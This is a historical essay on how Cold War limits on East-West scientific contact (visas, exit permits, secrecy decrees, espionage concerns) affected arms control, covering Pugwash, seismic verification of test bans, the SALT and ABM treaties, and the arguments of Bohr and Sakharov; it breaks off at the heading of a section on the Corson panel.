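# Cold War Limits on Scientific Contact Between East and West and Their Effect on Arms Control

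## Scientists, rival blocs and the treaties at stake

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from shortly after the Second World War until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. For most of that time both governments restricted scientific contact, meaning meetings, visits, correspondence and shared publication between scientists of the two blocs. Over the same decades they negotiated a handful of agreements to limit nuclear weapons, and the negotiations repeatedly raised technical questions that politicians could not answer alone. The restrictions and the treaties therefore often involved the same people. Physicists who knew whether a missile defence would work had usually learned it in secret work, which was why their governments worried about letting them talk to foreigners.

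### Four kinds of limit

The United States kept foreign scientists out by refusing them visas, above all under the McCarran laws of 1950 and 1952, which barred communists and many people with communist associations. Refusals continued long after scientific exchanges had become routine. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history of cooperation between the American and Soviet science academies, describes American officials closing particular laboratories to Soviet visitors, restricting the topics of conversation and sometimes denying visas altogether. The American hosts objected, with little success, that their own work was already published, while they knew little about the Soviet work.

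Governments could also stop their own scientists from leaving. Soviet citizens needed permission to leave the country, which the state granted or refused case by case. Officials often refused it, saying the applicant had once had access to state secrets. The National Research Council notes that no Soviet policy fixed how long such a person had to wait after that access ended. The United States also refused passports to some of its scientists, on a much smaller scale.

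In June 1947 the Soviet government also restricted publication with a decree, the USSR Council of Ministers' *List of Information Comprising State Secrets* (1947), that made it a crime to disclose anything on the list. The decree caused some alarm at the American embassy in Moscow. Kohler (1947) reported in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Kohler) to the Secretary of State* that one clause in effect classified all new scientific and technical information, and that a Soviet official who answered the embassy's ordinary requests for statistics now risked 8 to 12 years in a labour camp. Kohler also concluded that even if Moscow one day accepted international inspectors of atomic energy, they would have to work inside this system of secrecy.

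The least visible limit was on sharing information within a single government. In 1958 an American working group studied what the country would lose by stopping nuclear tests. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the covering note, told regular participants in the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, that they could consult a copy of the study in the Executive Secretary's office. That restriction was mild compared with the Soviet military's practice in the 1970s of keeping facts about Soviet weapons from the Soviet diplomats who were negotiating over them.

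Lifting one of these limits often left the others in place. A Soviet physicist with exit permission and an American visa could attend a conference and still be unable to share anything useful, because the law forbade it or because nobody at home had passed on the information.

### What the governments needed scientists for

In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that no country could explode a nuclear weapon without other countries recording it, so the two sides could ban tests immediately, without inspectors. Eisenhower replied in public that this was probably true of very large weapons and false of the rest. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* quotes both men and calls verification the most persistent barrier to a test ban. Much of the dispute was about physics, specifically whether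 a seismic station in another country could detect a small explosion under Soviet soil, and each leader had picked the answer that suited his policy.

Missile defence could set off an arms race, because nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Suppose a state wants 200 warheads to reach their targets, and its rival installs 100 interceptors that might each stop one. The state now needs 300 warheads. It will probably build more, since it cannot see how well the interceptors work and its generals will assume that they work well. The rival sees the larger force and adds interceptors. American engineers did develop missiles carrying several warheads each, partly to overcome missile defences. Whether the spiral would start depended on matters that physicists and engineers understood best, such as whether an interceptor could tell a warhead from a cheap decoy,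 and whether adding a warhead cost less than adding the means to stop it.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, points out that verification is a political judgement as well as a technical one. Seismologists can estimate the smallest explosion that a network will reliably identify, but they cannot settle whether a smaller, undetected explosion would matter. People who distrusted the Soviet leadership, or who thought testing valuable, demanded stricter verification.

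### How a seismometer records a distant explosion

An underground explosion shakes the surrounding rock and sends waves through the Earth. A seismometer turns ground motion into a voltage, which a recorder plots against time. Modern instruments respond to movements as small as the spacing between atoms in a crystal, according to *Seismic monitoring*, a guide from the CTBTO, which now runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests.

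P-waves arrive first, squeezing and stretching the rock along their direction of travel. S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side, come later, and slower waves that run along the surface come last. The delay between the P-wave and the S-wave gives the distance to the source. If P-waves travel at 6 kilometres a second and S-waves at 3.5, which is typical of the upper crust, each second of delay means about 8.4 kilometres. Over thousands of kilometres the waves pass through deeper and faster rock, so seismologists look the distance up in tables instead. They can then combine the distances from several stations to locate the source.

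Noise is the main limit on detection. Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly shake the ground, and this hides weak signals. Seismologists reduce the problem by building stations on hard rock in remote places and by combining many sensors into an array. By the 1980s these methods worked very well, and negotiators in 1958 had nothing comparable. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces the trace of a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton (the energy of 250 tons of TNT) that an array in Norway recorded from 3,800 kilometres away in July 1985. The signal was about thirty times the level of the noise.

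Detecting a seismic event is easier than determining whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock equally in all directions and sends out strong P-waves, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of crust slip past each other and generate much more side-to-side motion. An analyst can see this difference in a strong, clean recording. But the rock along the way distorts the waves, differently in each region, and in a small event noise hides the weaker parts of the signal, which are often the parts needed to identify the source. Small explosions therefore look more like earthquakes than large explosions do, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Analysts also have many earthquakes to distinguish from explosions, since the CTBTO counts several thousand a year above magnitude 4 worldwide.

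A seismic event hundreds of kilometres down must be an earthquake, because nobody can drill a test shaft that deep. By 1988, depth and location alone were enough to classify over 90 percent of Soviet seismic events as earthquakes. A country trying to hide a test could set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which could shrink its low-frequency signal by a factor of up to 70. It could also wait for an earthquake to mask the test. The Office of Technology Assessment prints a Norwegian recording in which a Soviet test of about half a kiloton came roughly a minute after a large earthquake. The test was invisible with the usual filter but showed up with a filter for higher frequencies.

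This is why the test-ban talks kept returning to the question of access. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have picked up higher frequencies, which would have helped more with identifying events than with detecting them. Negotiators discussed manned stations, called control posts, and sealed, unmanned stations, called "black boxes". In 1958 the official East-West Conference of Experts proposed a monitoring network with some 170 to 180 control posts on land. The United States and Britain demanded on-site inspections, in which foreigners would visit the location of a suspicious event that the instruments could not explain.

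### The four agreements

American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the air, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The three governments had spent years trying for a ban on all tests, but settled for one covering the environments where, according to the U.S. State Department, both sides agreed that their existing systems could police a ban. The treaty ended Soviet, American and British fallout from open-air testing. As Burr and Montford observe in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), it also made underground testing routine, and so did little to slow the development of new warheads.

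The next two agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two sites for anti-ballistic missile systems, which defend against incoming missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one. The treaty had no end date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

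The SALT I Interim Agreement, which was meant to last five years, limited offensive missiles. It froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and capped submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950, respectively. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. Each side checked compliance by national technical means, its own satellites and other instruments observing from outside. Both promised not to interfere with the other's, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*.

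SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* also lists a limit of 1,320 on systems carrying several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended any hope of ratification. Both governments said they would keep to the limits anyway, but the United States dropped that commitment in 1986.

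None of the four agreements required foreign inspectors to enter the Soviet Union. Closed borders and secrecy may have pushed the negotiators towards things that could be counted by satellite, or the governments may never have wanted more than that.

### Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences, the best-known private channel between scientists of the two blocs, had their origins in an accident. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific exploded with far more force than its designers expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, with Albert Einstein and nine others, responded in July 1955 with a manifesto that asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. Anne Eaton, his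 hostess, wrote to her father that week that the Soviet party of four had flown for 18 hours (Eaton, 1957, *Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*). The organisers invited people as individuals, and the conferences that followed were meant to influence governments, keep scientists talking to one another and educate the public. British Pugwash says that the conferences are widely credited with laying the foundations of the 1963 and 1972 treaties, but Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, caution that the talks were informal, that many of the relevant records remain classified, and that their influence on governments is difficult to assess.

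### Contact and agreements, 1946 to 1991

| Years | Scientific contact | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–47 | Wartime contact ends. An American law of 1946 and the Soviet decree of 1947 widen secrecy. | Talks on international control of atomic energy open at the United Nations and fail. |
| 1950–52 | The McCarran laws restrict entry to the United States. | No agreement. |
| 1955–57 | Visits resume; each country receives about 50 scientists in 1956–57. Pugwash begins. | The Soviet Union proposes an end to tests (May 1955). |
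| 1958–59 | The governments sign an exchange agreement (January 1958), and the two science academies sign their own (1959). | The Conference of Experts meets (July–August 1958). A three-year pause in testing begins that November. |
| 1960–61 | The Soviet Union shoots down an American U-2 spy plane, then expels several Western exchange participants and postpones academy visits. | The Paris summit collapses (May 1960). Soviet tests resume (September 1961). |
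| 1963 | Academy exchanges continue. | Partial Test Ban Treaty (August). |
| 1969–72 | The governments agree on wider scientific cooperation (1972). | SALT opens (1969). ABM Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement (May 1972). |
| 1973–79 | Academy exchanges peak at 167 person-months a year in each direction. | A treaty caps underground tests at 150 kilotons (1974). SALT II (June 1979). |
| 1980–84 | The American academy suspends joint seminars over the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Individual visits continue. | SALT II stays unratified. |
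| 1985–87 | The American academy restores its programme (1985). American seismologists set up stations near the main Soviet test site (1986). | The United States abandons the SALT II limits (1986). A treaty abolishes intermediate-range missiles (1987). |
| 1988–91 | Thousands of people whom the Soviet state had refused exit leave each year. | The US Senate approves two testing treaties from the 1970s (1990). START I cuts long-range weapons (July 1991). |

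Contact and agreements rose and fell roughly together, but that is weak evidence that one caused the other. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* found that the number of people exchanged tended to lag about two years behind political events, which suggests that politics drove the visits. However, those figures cover academic exchanges in general, and a single conversation between two well-placed weapons physicists would hardly show up in them. When the American academy stopped its seminars in 1980, it exempted one new series of private talks with Soviet colleagues on arms control.

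Governments limited scientific contact to stop spies, and some also had other things to hide. Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union during the test-ban talks, later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford). Did the limits delay these agreements or weaken them, and what did they protect in return?

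## The view that limits on contact damaged arms control

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, made the case against atomic secrecy a year before the first atomic bomb exploded. After he escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, the British government told him about the secret American-British project to build the bomb. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, who met with him at length that August. The public could not read any of it until June 1950, when Bohr (1950) printed passages from it and from two later memoranda in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, where he called for an "open world".

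### Bohr: openness before agreement

The first atomic bombs took an enormous industrial effort, but Bohr expected the methods to become simpler until any large industrial country could build them. Each country would then fear that the others were arming in secret, and a treaty could relieve that fear only if it let every country check. Control, he reasoned, therefore required open access to scientific results and the right to inspect every major industrial and military plant. He thought inspection would work well if governments allowed it, because producing the explosive material was such unusual work.

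Early in the plan, physicists who had known one another before the war could sound out the other side through what Bohr called "preliminary and non-committal contact", so that no government had to risk a formal offer. Once controls existed, a standing committee of experts would follow technical developments and recommend changes.

Niels Bohr wanted the approach to Moscow to come while the Soviet Union was still an ally and the bomb was unfinished, but no such approach followed. He had warned that the same offer might look like coercion if it came later. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union and thought very early consultation was essential.

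Negotiators at the postwar United Nations talks on atomic energy treated openness as one part of an eventual agreement. When the talks stalled, Bohr decided that governments that knew so little about each other would never reach an agreement unless they first took a step towards openness. In 1948 he suggested to the American Secretary of State that the United States offer immediate mutual access to information of any kind. He thought even a refusal would help, because a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause.

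That last step is shaky, because a government may keep inspectors out either to prepare an attack or to hide its weakness, and outsiders cannot tell which. Khrushchev later gave weakness as the Soviet reason, but an American planner in 1950 would have been reckless to assume it. Bohr's remedy also went far beyond scientific contact, since a generous visa policy would not have opened any plutonium plants. He made a narrower claim about scientists, that secrecy had split them into separate camps. If he was right, secrecy had cut off the people best placed to start a conversation. His own letter was first published in Russian 35 years after he wrote it, when *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced it.

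### Sakharov: why a closed society is hard to trust

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, came to a similar conclusion from within the Soviet Union. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, but the Soviet government would not let him travel to Oslo, so his wife read his lecture there. In the lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Sakharov (1975) argued that disarmament was inconceivable without an open society, which he said included the rights to publish and to travel. As an example, he said that Soviet children lacked the freedom of Danish children, who could cycle to the Adriatic without anyone calling them spies.

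Under Sakharov's ideal disarmament agreement, each government would first declare its military strength, from the number of its warheads to the number of people liable for service. The parties would next even out the differences in each region and type of force, and then all reduce in proportion. Everything after the first step depends on the declarations being true. An American president who declared too few warheads would have to get the lie past Congress, the newspapers and thousands of employees who were free to resign and talk, while a Soviet leader would not face these obstacles. Sakharov also wanted international inspection groups, but he said that these too required greater openness in society.

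The United States signed both of the 1972 agreements with a thoroughly closed Soviet Union, three years before Sakharov's lecture, which seems to refute him. But those treaties limited large objects that satellites could count, and Sakharov was talking about something much more ambitious, with declared totals, deep cuts and a halt to new weapons. His claim is more plausible if it means that a closed state can make arms agreements only about things that others can see from outside.

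Sakharov supported contact only on certain conditions. He complained that détente, the relaxation of tension in the 1970s, allowed totalitarian states to sponge off the intellectual work of others, and he compared cooperation based on fear of them to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. American officials could have cited these views to justify refusing visas. Whereas Bohr would have offered openness first and hoped for trust to follow, Sakharov wanted exchange and disarmament to go together with civil rights from the beginning. An essay published by the Sakharov Center calls this link between peace and human rights his central concept, though it was not the starting point of his first famous essay, in 1968. He kept to it through his exile in Gorky, and TIME's *Of Arms and Reforms* printed speeches from soon after his return in which he made the connection again.

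### From a conversation to a change of policy

Bohr and Sakharov explained why openness matters, but they did not say how a conversation between two physicists ends up changing what a government does. Political scientists worked on that in the 1990s. Their accounts fit together into a chain with four links:

1. Scientists from the two sides agree on technical facts, such as the smallest explosion that a seismic network can identify.
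2. They come to share concepts, meaning ideas about what makes war more or less likely and what a sensible agreement would look like.
3. They carry these facts and concepts to their own leaders.
4. The leaders change policy.

The second link requires more than the first, because two physicists can agree that an interceptor will stop half the warheads fired at it and still disagree about whether building it would be wise. When scientists agree on both the technical facts and the policy, they can also invent things together, such as the "black box" seismic stations that scientists proposed in the early 1960s.

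Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, concentrated on the concepts. No country had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had no experience of one. Their expectations came largely from theories and models made by a fairly small group of American experts. Adler calls this group an epistemic community, a network of people with a recognised claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

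The policy in this case was arms control, a new idea in the 1950s. Disarmers wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and some strategists wanted to be able to win a war with them. Arms controllers held that two enemies could share an interest in keeping each other's retaliatory forces safe, because a country that is sure it can strike back has no reason to fire first. According to Adler, most senior American officers found this odd, since it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

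Adler describes the process as a kind of evolution. The experts produced ideas, and the American government selected some of them as its basis for negotiation. These ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty. This worked even though the experts did not agree on everything. Adler describes several factions that stayed allied mainly because they had the same opponents.

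His account gives only limited support to the case against restrictions, because its first half takes place entirely inside the United States. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, was directing a secret American government study when he became convinced, without help from any Soviet colleague, that no defence could save the American population. On this account, the limits of the early 1950s may have done little harm, since the Americans had not yet worked out a theory to pass on, and the more serious harm would have come from limits that obstructed contact once they had. Once an idea had become American policy, diplomats could also carry it to Moscow, even if no physicist got a visa.

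### Hard to reach, quick to act

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, studied how outsiders' ideas reached Soviet leaders. A handful of people at the top decided Soviet security policy, and an idea that did not reach them had no effect, because there was no opposition party, free press or independent legislature to take it up. But a Soviet leader who accepted an idea could order the change, and opponents in the ministries had few ways to stop him. American politics worked more or less the other way round, since outsiders could take an idea to many people but many people could also block it.

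Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, supports this by comparing the influence of disarmament campaigners before and after the Soviet system opened up. In the 1980s they had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989 they could speak and meet freely, but they achieved less. However, a lot else changed after 1989, including how much attention people in Moscow could give to disarmament.

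He cites Soviet party files that illustrate how restricted this contact was. On 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, the secretary general of Pugwash, wrote to a Soviet academician to propose a meeting in Geneva that might help settle technical disagreements in the official test-ban talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet academy asked the party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation. The request reached the committee's Secretariat on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

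Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), used Russian archives and interviews to extend the argument across the period from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concluded that Pugwash and similar groups were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy, because they "supplied both information and ideas to that closed society". Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, adds that the scientists got a hearing because they and their organisations had credibility, despite officials who regarded them as amateurs. Kraft and colleagues call the book the seminal work on Pugwash and the only in-depth study of its Soviet group, which means that much of this theory rests on one scholar's reading of the files.

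If Evangelista is right, the number of scientists who travelled is a poor measure of the damage that limits did. Most visitors had no route to the leadership, and keeping them at home would have changed nothing in arms control. A very few did, and denying one of them a visa or exit permission could close that route entirely. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who became Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on nuclear arms control, was one of them. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), written for a meeting on Bohr's letter, the American physicist Frank von Hippel credits him with opening Soviet weapons programmes to foreign scrutiny and thereby helping to end the arms race.

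### What would confirm or refute each link

A chain of this kind is fragile. If each of the four links has a 70 percent chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance that all four hold is only about 24 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A restriction that halves the chance of any one link holding lowers this to 12 percent. However, governments had more than one channel, so the harm from a restriction depends heavily on which others stayed open. With three independent channels, each with a 24 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 56 percent, and closing one lowers it only to 42 percent.

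| Link | Limits that can break it | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on facts | Visa refusals; secrecy about data | Estimates converge after specialists meet, while those who stayed away keep their old figures | Estimates had already converged through journals, or delegates were following instructions |
| Shared concepts | Supervised delegations; refusals that prevent repeat meetings | A concept turns up in confidential papers soon after their author met it abroad | The same concept appears in earlier work at home, or only in propaganda |
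| Access to leaders | Secrecy within a government; exclusion of scientists with foreign contacts | Diaries or memoranda show a scientist briefing the leader | The leader already had the argument from diplomats or spies |
| Change of policy | None directly | The leader reverses course after the briefing, against military advice | The leader had decided earlier, or a shortage of money forced the change |

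Evidence for shared concepts is easy to overrate. Gorbachev's speech to the party congress in February 1986 closely resembled the report of an international commission on security, and one of his foreign-policy advisers had sat on that commission. The commission may have influenced him, or he may have already made up his mind and borrowed respectable foreign phrases to defend his decision. Dates and confidential papers help distinguish influence from borrowing, and they will be important in the case of the Soviet scientists who changed their minds about missile defence.

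Agreement on facts could also work against a treaty. Seismologists who pooled their records might have concluded that a country could hide small tests, which would have weakened the case for a ban. People who think the limits damaged arms control tend to assume that better information favours restraint, which may often be true but is not guaranteed.

The change of policy is the hardest part to trace to scientists, because leaders have many reasons for what they do. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars of the end of the Cold War had built dozens of elaborate models of the influence of ideas, but only a few bare accounts of the economic pressures on the Soviet Union. If those pressures explain the timing of a Soviet concession equally well, scientists deserve less credit for it. Evangelista designed his study to address this problem by comparing issues on which outside campaigners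 were active with issues on which they were not, and times when Soviet politics offered an opening with times when it did not. He also included cases in which Soviet policy stayed hard-line. The view that limits on contact damaged arms control can be right only if Soviet policy moderated more often when campaigners were active during an opening than when there was an opening alone.

Any test of this sort would miss some influence. Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which officials make policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. A change in the climate of opinion leaves no memorandum, and neither does a meeting that never took place because someone was refused a visa. Those are the meetings that the limits are supposed to have prevented.

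## The view that Soviet technical espionage justified limits on contact

The American officials who refused visas to Soviet scientists thought that some meetings should be prevented. They argued this most fully in the early 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended a decade of friendlier relations and the CIA had begun to publish some of what it knew about Soviet technical espionage. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained in January 1982 that scientific exchanges had mostly "not been reciprocal" and that Moscow exploited them, under central direction, to strengthen its forces. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the network of the KGB, the Soviet security service, to a gigantic vacuum cleaner. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the report of a National Academy of Sciences panel that examined these complaints,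 quotes both men.

### An uneven trade

The United States relied on better weapons to offset the larger numbers of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. A public CIA paper of April 1982, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), started from this point. Because American technology was generally ahead, equal numbers of visits did not bring equal gains. An American who spent a year in a Soviet semiconductor laboratory might return with some good theory, while a Soviet visitor to an American one might learn a production method that Soviet factories had struggled with for years. The Soviet authorities also chose who travelled and questioned them on their return, whereas American scientists mostly went where their own research took them.

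According to the CIA, the visitors were generally experts, and many had connections to classified work at home. One Soviet scientist had joined American research on fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it, and the CIA thought he had almost certainly gone home to work on related weapons. In each of the two previous years, American reviewers had found that more than a third of 50 proposals for an exchange of graduate students and young faculty were completely unacceptable because of the technology the United States might lose.

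The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a secret version written that February, was blunter. It described an East European intelligence service that regularly invited American professors to teach at its country's universities to identify those worth recruiting. A defector from that service said it often did not need to recruit American scientists because they were so talkative.

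Soviet engineers could read American journals without sending anyone abroad. But the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* argued that so much was published that they could hardly tell from journals alone which lines of research were the most promising, and that first-hand contact helped them choose. This argument is awkward for people who think contact helped arms control, because they value contact for much the same reason, which is that specialists convey judgements in conversation that published papers leave out.

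Officials also thought that research had become harder to protect. Wallerstein (1982) explains in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* that physicists in microelectronics increasingly did fundamental work alongside people who were turning it into manufacturing "recipes", and that many of the resulting products had both civilian and military uses. As a result, keeping out weapons engineers while admitting pure physicists no longer separated risky visitors from harmless ones.

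### The charge against Pugwash

Some American politicians thought Soviet scientists could also do harm without stealing anything. In May 1961 Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, released a 143-page staff analysis, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences* (1961), which concentrated on the conference in Moscow the year before. The historian Paul Rubinson describes it in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). Dodd's staff portrayed the communist delegates as captives of a dogma who came to use the conferences for Soviet purposes, and the Americans as dupes. The staff conceded that Western scientists sometimes argued strongly, but claimed they could not compete with their communist counterparts.

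The evidence for this was thin. Rubinson found that Dodd's sources were favourable accounts of Pugwash in left-wing publications, which show little more than that communists liked the conferences. Dodd still had a better case than his evidence suggests, because Soviet delegates needed the party's permission to attend and so were not free to say whatever they thought. But the staff analysis never established that influence ran in only one direction. The Soviet files that Evangelista read suggest that American ideas also reached Moscow, sometimes through the same supervised delegates.

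Conservative senators revived the charge in the hearings on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. After the 1960 Moscow conference, Jerome Wiesner had told the State Department that the Soviet side was willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. The senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to him while their government planned new tests. The Soviet Union did resume testing in September 1961, which gave the accusation some support. The scientists may have been sincere and unaware of their government's plans, but in that case their assurances were of little use to a negotiator. The Senate approved the treaty anyway. The subcommittee returned to the subject in 1964 with a second staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*.

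### How the Soviet system collected technology

The Soviet Union ran its technical espionage much like a purchasing department. Western governments learned how it worked largely from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who passed documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982 under the code name "Farewell". *Balancing the National Interest*, a later National Academies study of export controls, identifies these documents as a source for the fullest public account of the system, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). That account named no agency as its author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy with a covering note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, which said the recipient might find the graphics and style familiar.

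At the centre was the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, which coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. A request went through it in roughly this order:

1. Designers in one of twelve defence industries asked for a Western document or piece of equipment.
2. The VPK turned the request into a numbered "requirement" with a priority and a sum of money, and often the name of a company that had the item.
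3. It assigned the requirement to one or more collectors. These included the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence), the Ministry of Foreign Trade and civilian science bodies, and the East European intelligence services also helped.
4. The industry that received the item reported how useful it had been and how many rubles it had saved.

In the late 1970s the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for acquiring Western technology, which the Pentagon valued at 1.4 billion dollars in 1980 prices. It allotted more than 200,000 rubles to obtain research documents on American ideas for missile defence, a subject that American and Soviet scientists had already been discussing at Pugwash. It also requested an American machine that tested computer memory. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design.

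The KGB's technical branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected scientific information as part of their work. Many posed as trade officials or embassy science attachés. KGB officers also posed as members of academic exchanges, which GRU officers seem to have done less often.

A second programme used front companies and Western middlemen to buy factory equipment in bulk, in violation of export controls. Over about ten years it acquired several thousand major pieces of equipment for making microchips. The Pentagon attributed much of the Soviet progress in microelectronics to this equipment, and estimated that the Western lead in the field had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985.

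### How much came through academic exchange

The CIA's April 1982 paper gave no percentage for exchanges. It said that Soviet intelligence and its East European partners had obtained the "overwhelming majority" of the militarily significant technology acquired. The agency thought legal acquisitions were still important because they often supplied the missing part of something stolen.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense had better numbers three years later. From 1976 to 1980, Soviet collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements, and the intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 percent of them. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the state committees for science and technology and for foreign economic relations, which worked mainly in the open among scientists and businessmen, together satisfied about 20 percent. Soviet users rated only 5 to 10 percent of what they received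 as most significant. The intelligence services supplied about 90 percent of that material, and the three open collectors supplied about 5 percent.

That is very little in absolute terms. Five to 10 percent of 3,500 requirements is 175 to 350, and 5 percent of those is roughly 9 to 18 important acquisitions in five years.

But the percentages are based on who collected each item, so they don't directly show where it was collected. If a KGB officer on an academic exchange copied a report, it counted as a KGB success. The open collectors also went to business meetings, so some of their 5 percent was unrelated to universities. The true academic share could be higher or lower.

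The Pentagon listed seven scientific conferences that Soviet evaluators had found especially useful, on subjects such as radar and fibre optics. It named the KGB or the GRU as the collector at every one, so none would appear in the 5 percent. But the total gain from these conferences was modest. The Soviets estimated that the conferences had saved them about 100 man-years of research, while documents on the radar of one American fighter, the F-18, had saved over a thousand.

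The number of American universities on Soviet collection lists rose from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. The lists consisted mostly of requests for applied technology and engineering. The Pentagon noticed that the universities with the most entries also tended to receive more Soviet-bloc visitors in the relevant fields, but admitted that it had little data showing that particular visitors had orders to collect anything. The correlation is limited evidence of espionage by visitors, because a large research university such as MIT attracts honest visitors and intelligence officers for the same reasons.

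Some of the worst losses had nothing to do with scientific contact. Restrictions on visiting professors would not have stopped William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft who was short of money. He befriended a neighbour who was an executive of a Polish-owned company and also a Polish intelligence officer. According to the CIA paper that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, Bell sold him more than 20 highly classified reports over three years for $110,000.

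### From visas to conference papers

The new restrictions began before most of these figures existed. In February 1980, weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of Sakharov, the American Vacuum Society learned that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries to a conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage. The same month the State Department refused eight Soviet scientists visas for a meeting on fusion research. The intelligence reports of 1982 and 1985 gave the government more evidence for a policy it had already adopted.

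The demand for a licence rested on a broad definition of exporting. Under the American rules on arms exports, disclosing controlled technical data to a foreigner at a symposium inside the United States counted as exporting it, just as posting a blueprint to Moscow did. Officials could therefore apply laws written mainly for goods to a lecture. Wallerstein records the disputes that followed.

In December 1980 the director of a Pentagon programme on very fast microchips suggested that the export rules might cover unclassified research results, and that only American citizens and immigrants should work on projects the programme funded. The presidents of five universities, including Stanford and MIT, replied that the only realistic way to contain such research was to classify all of it. They added that this would be self-defeating, because most universities would not do classified research and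 their scientists would mostly prefer to change fields.

A year later the State Department set conditions on a planned visit to four American universities by N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert. He could discuss only the theory of robotics, and could not enter industrial plants or see any research funded by the Pentagon, even if it was unclassified. Stanford said it could not receive him on those terms. The government and the universities failed to find a compromise.

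The largest intervention came in August 1982, at a symposium of optical engineers in San Diego. Less than ten days before the meeting, the Defense Department told many speakers that presenting their papers might break export rules or the terms of their research contracts. Officials also warned speakers in person at the meeting. The 626 scheduled papers covered subjects including infrared optics and laser communication, and speakers withdrew more than 150 of them. Most of the withdrawn papers were by government employees or came from research the Pentagon had funded. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out that this raised the question of why the officials who funded the research had not reviewed the papers earlier.

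### The Corson panel's reply

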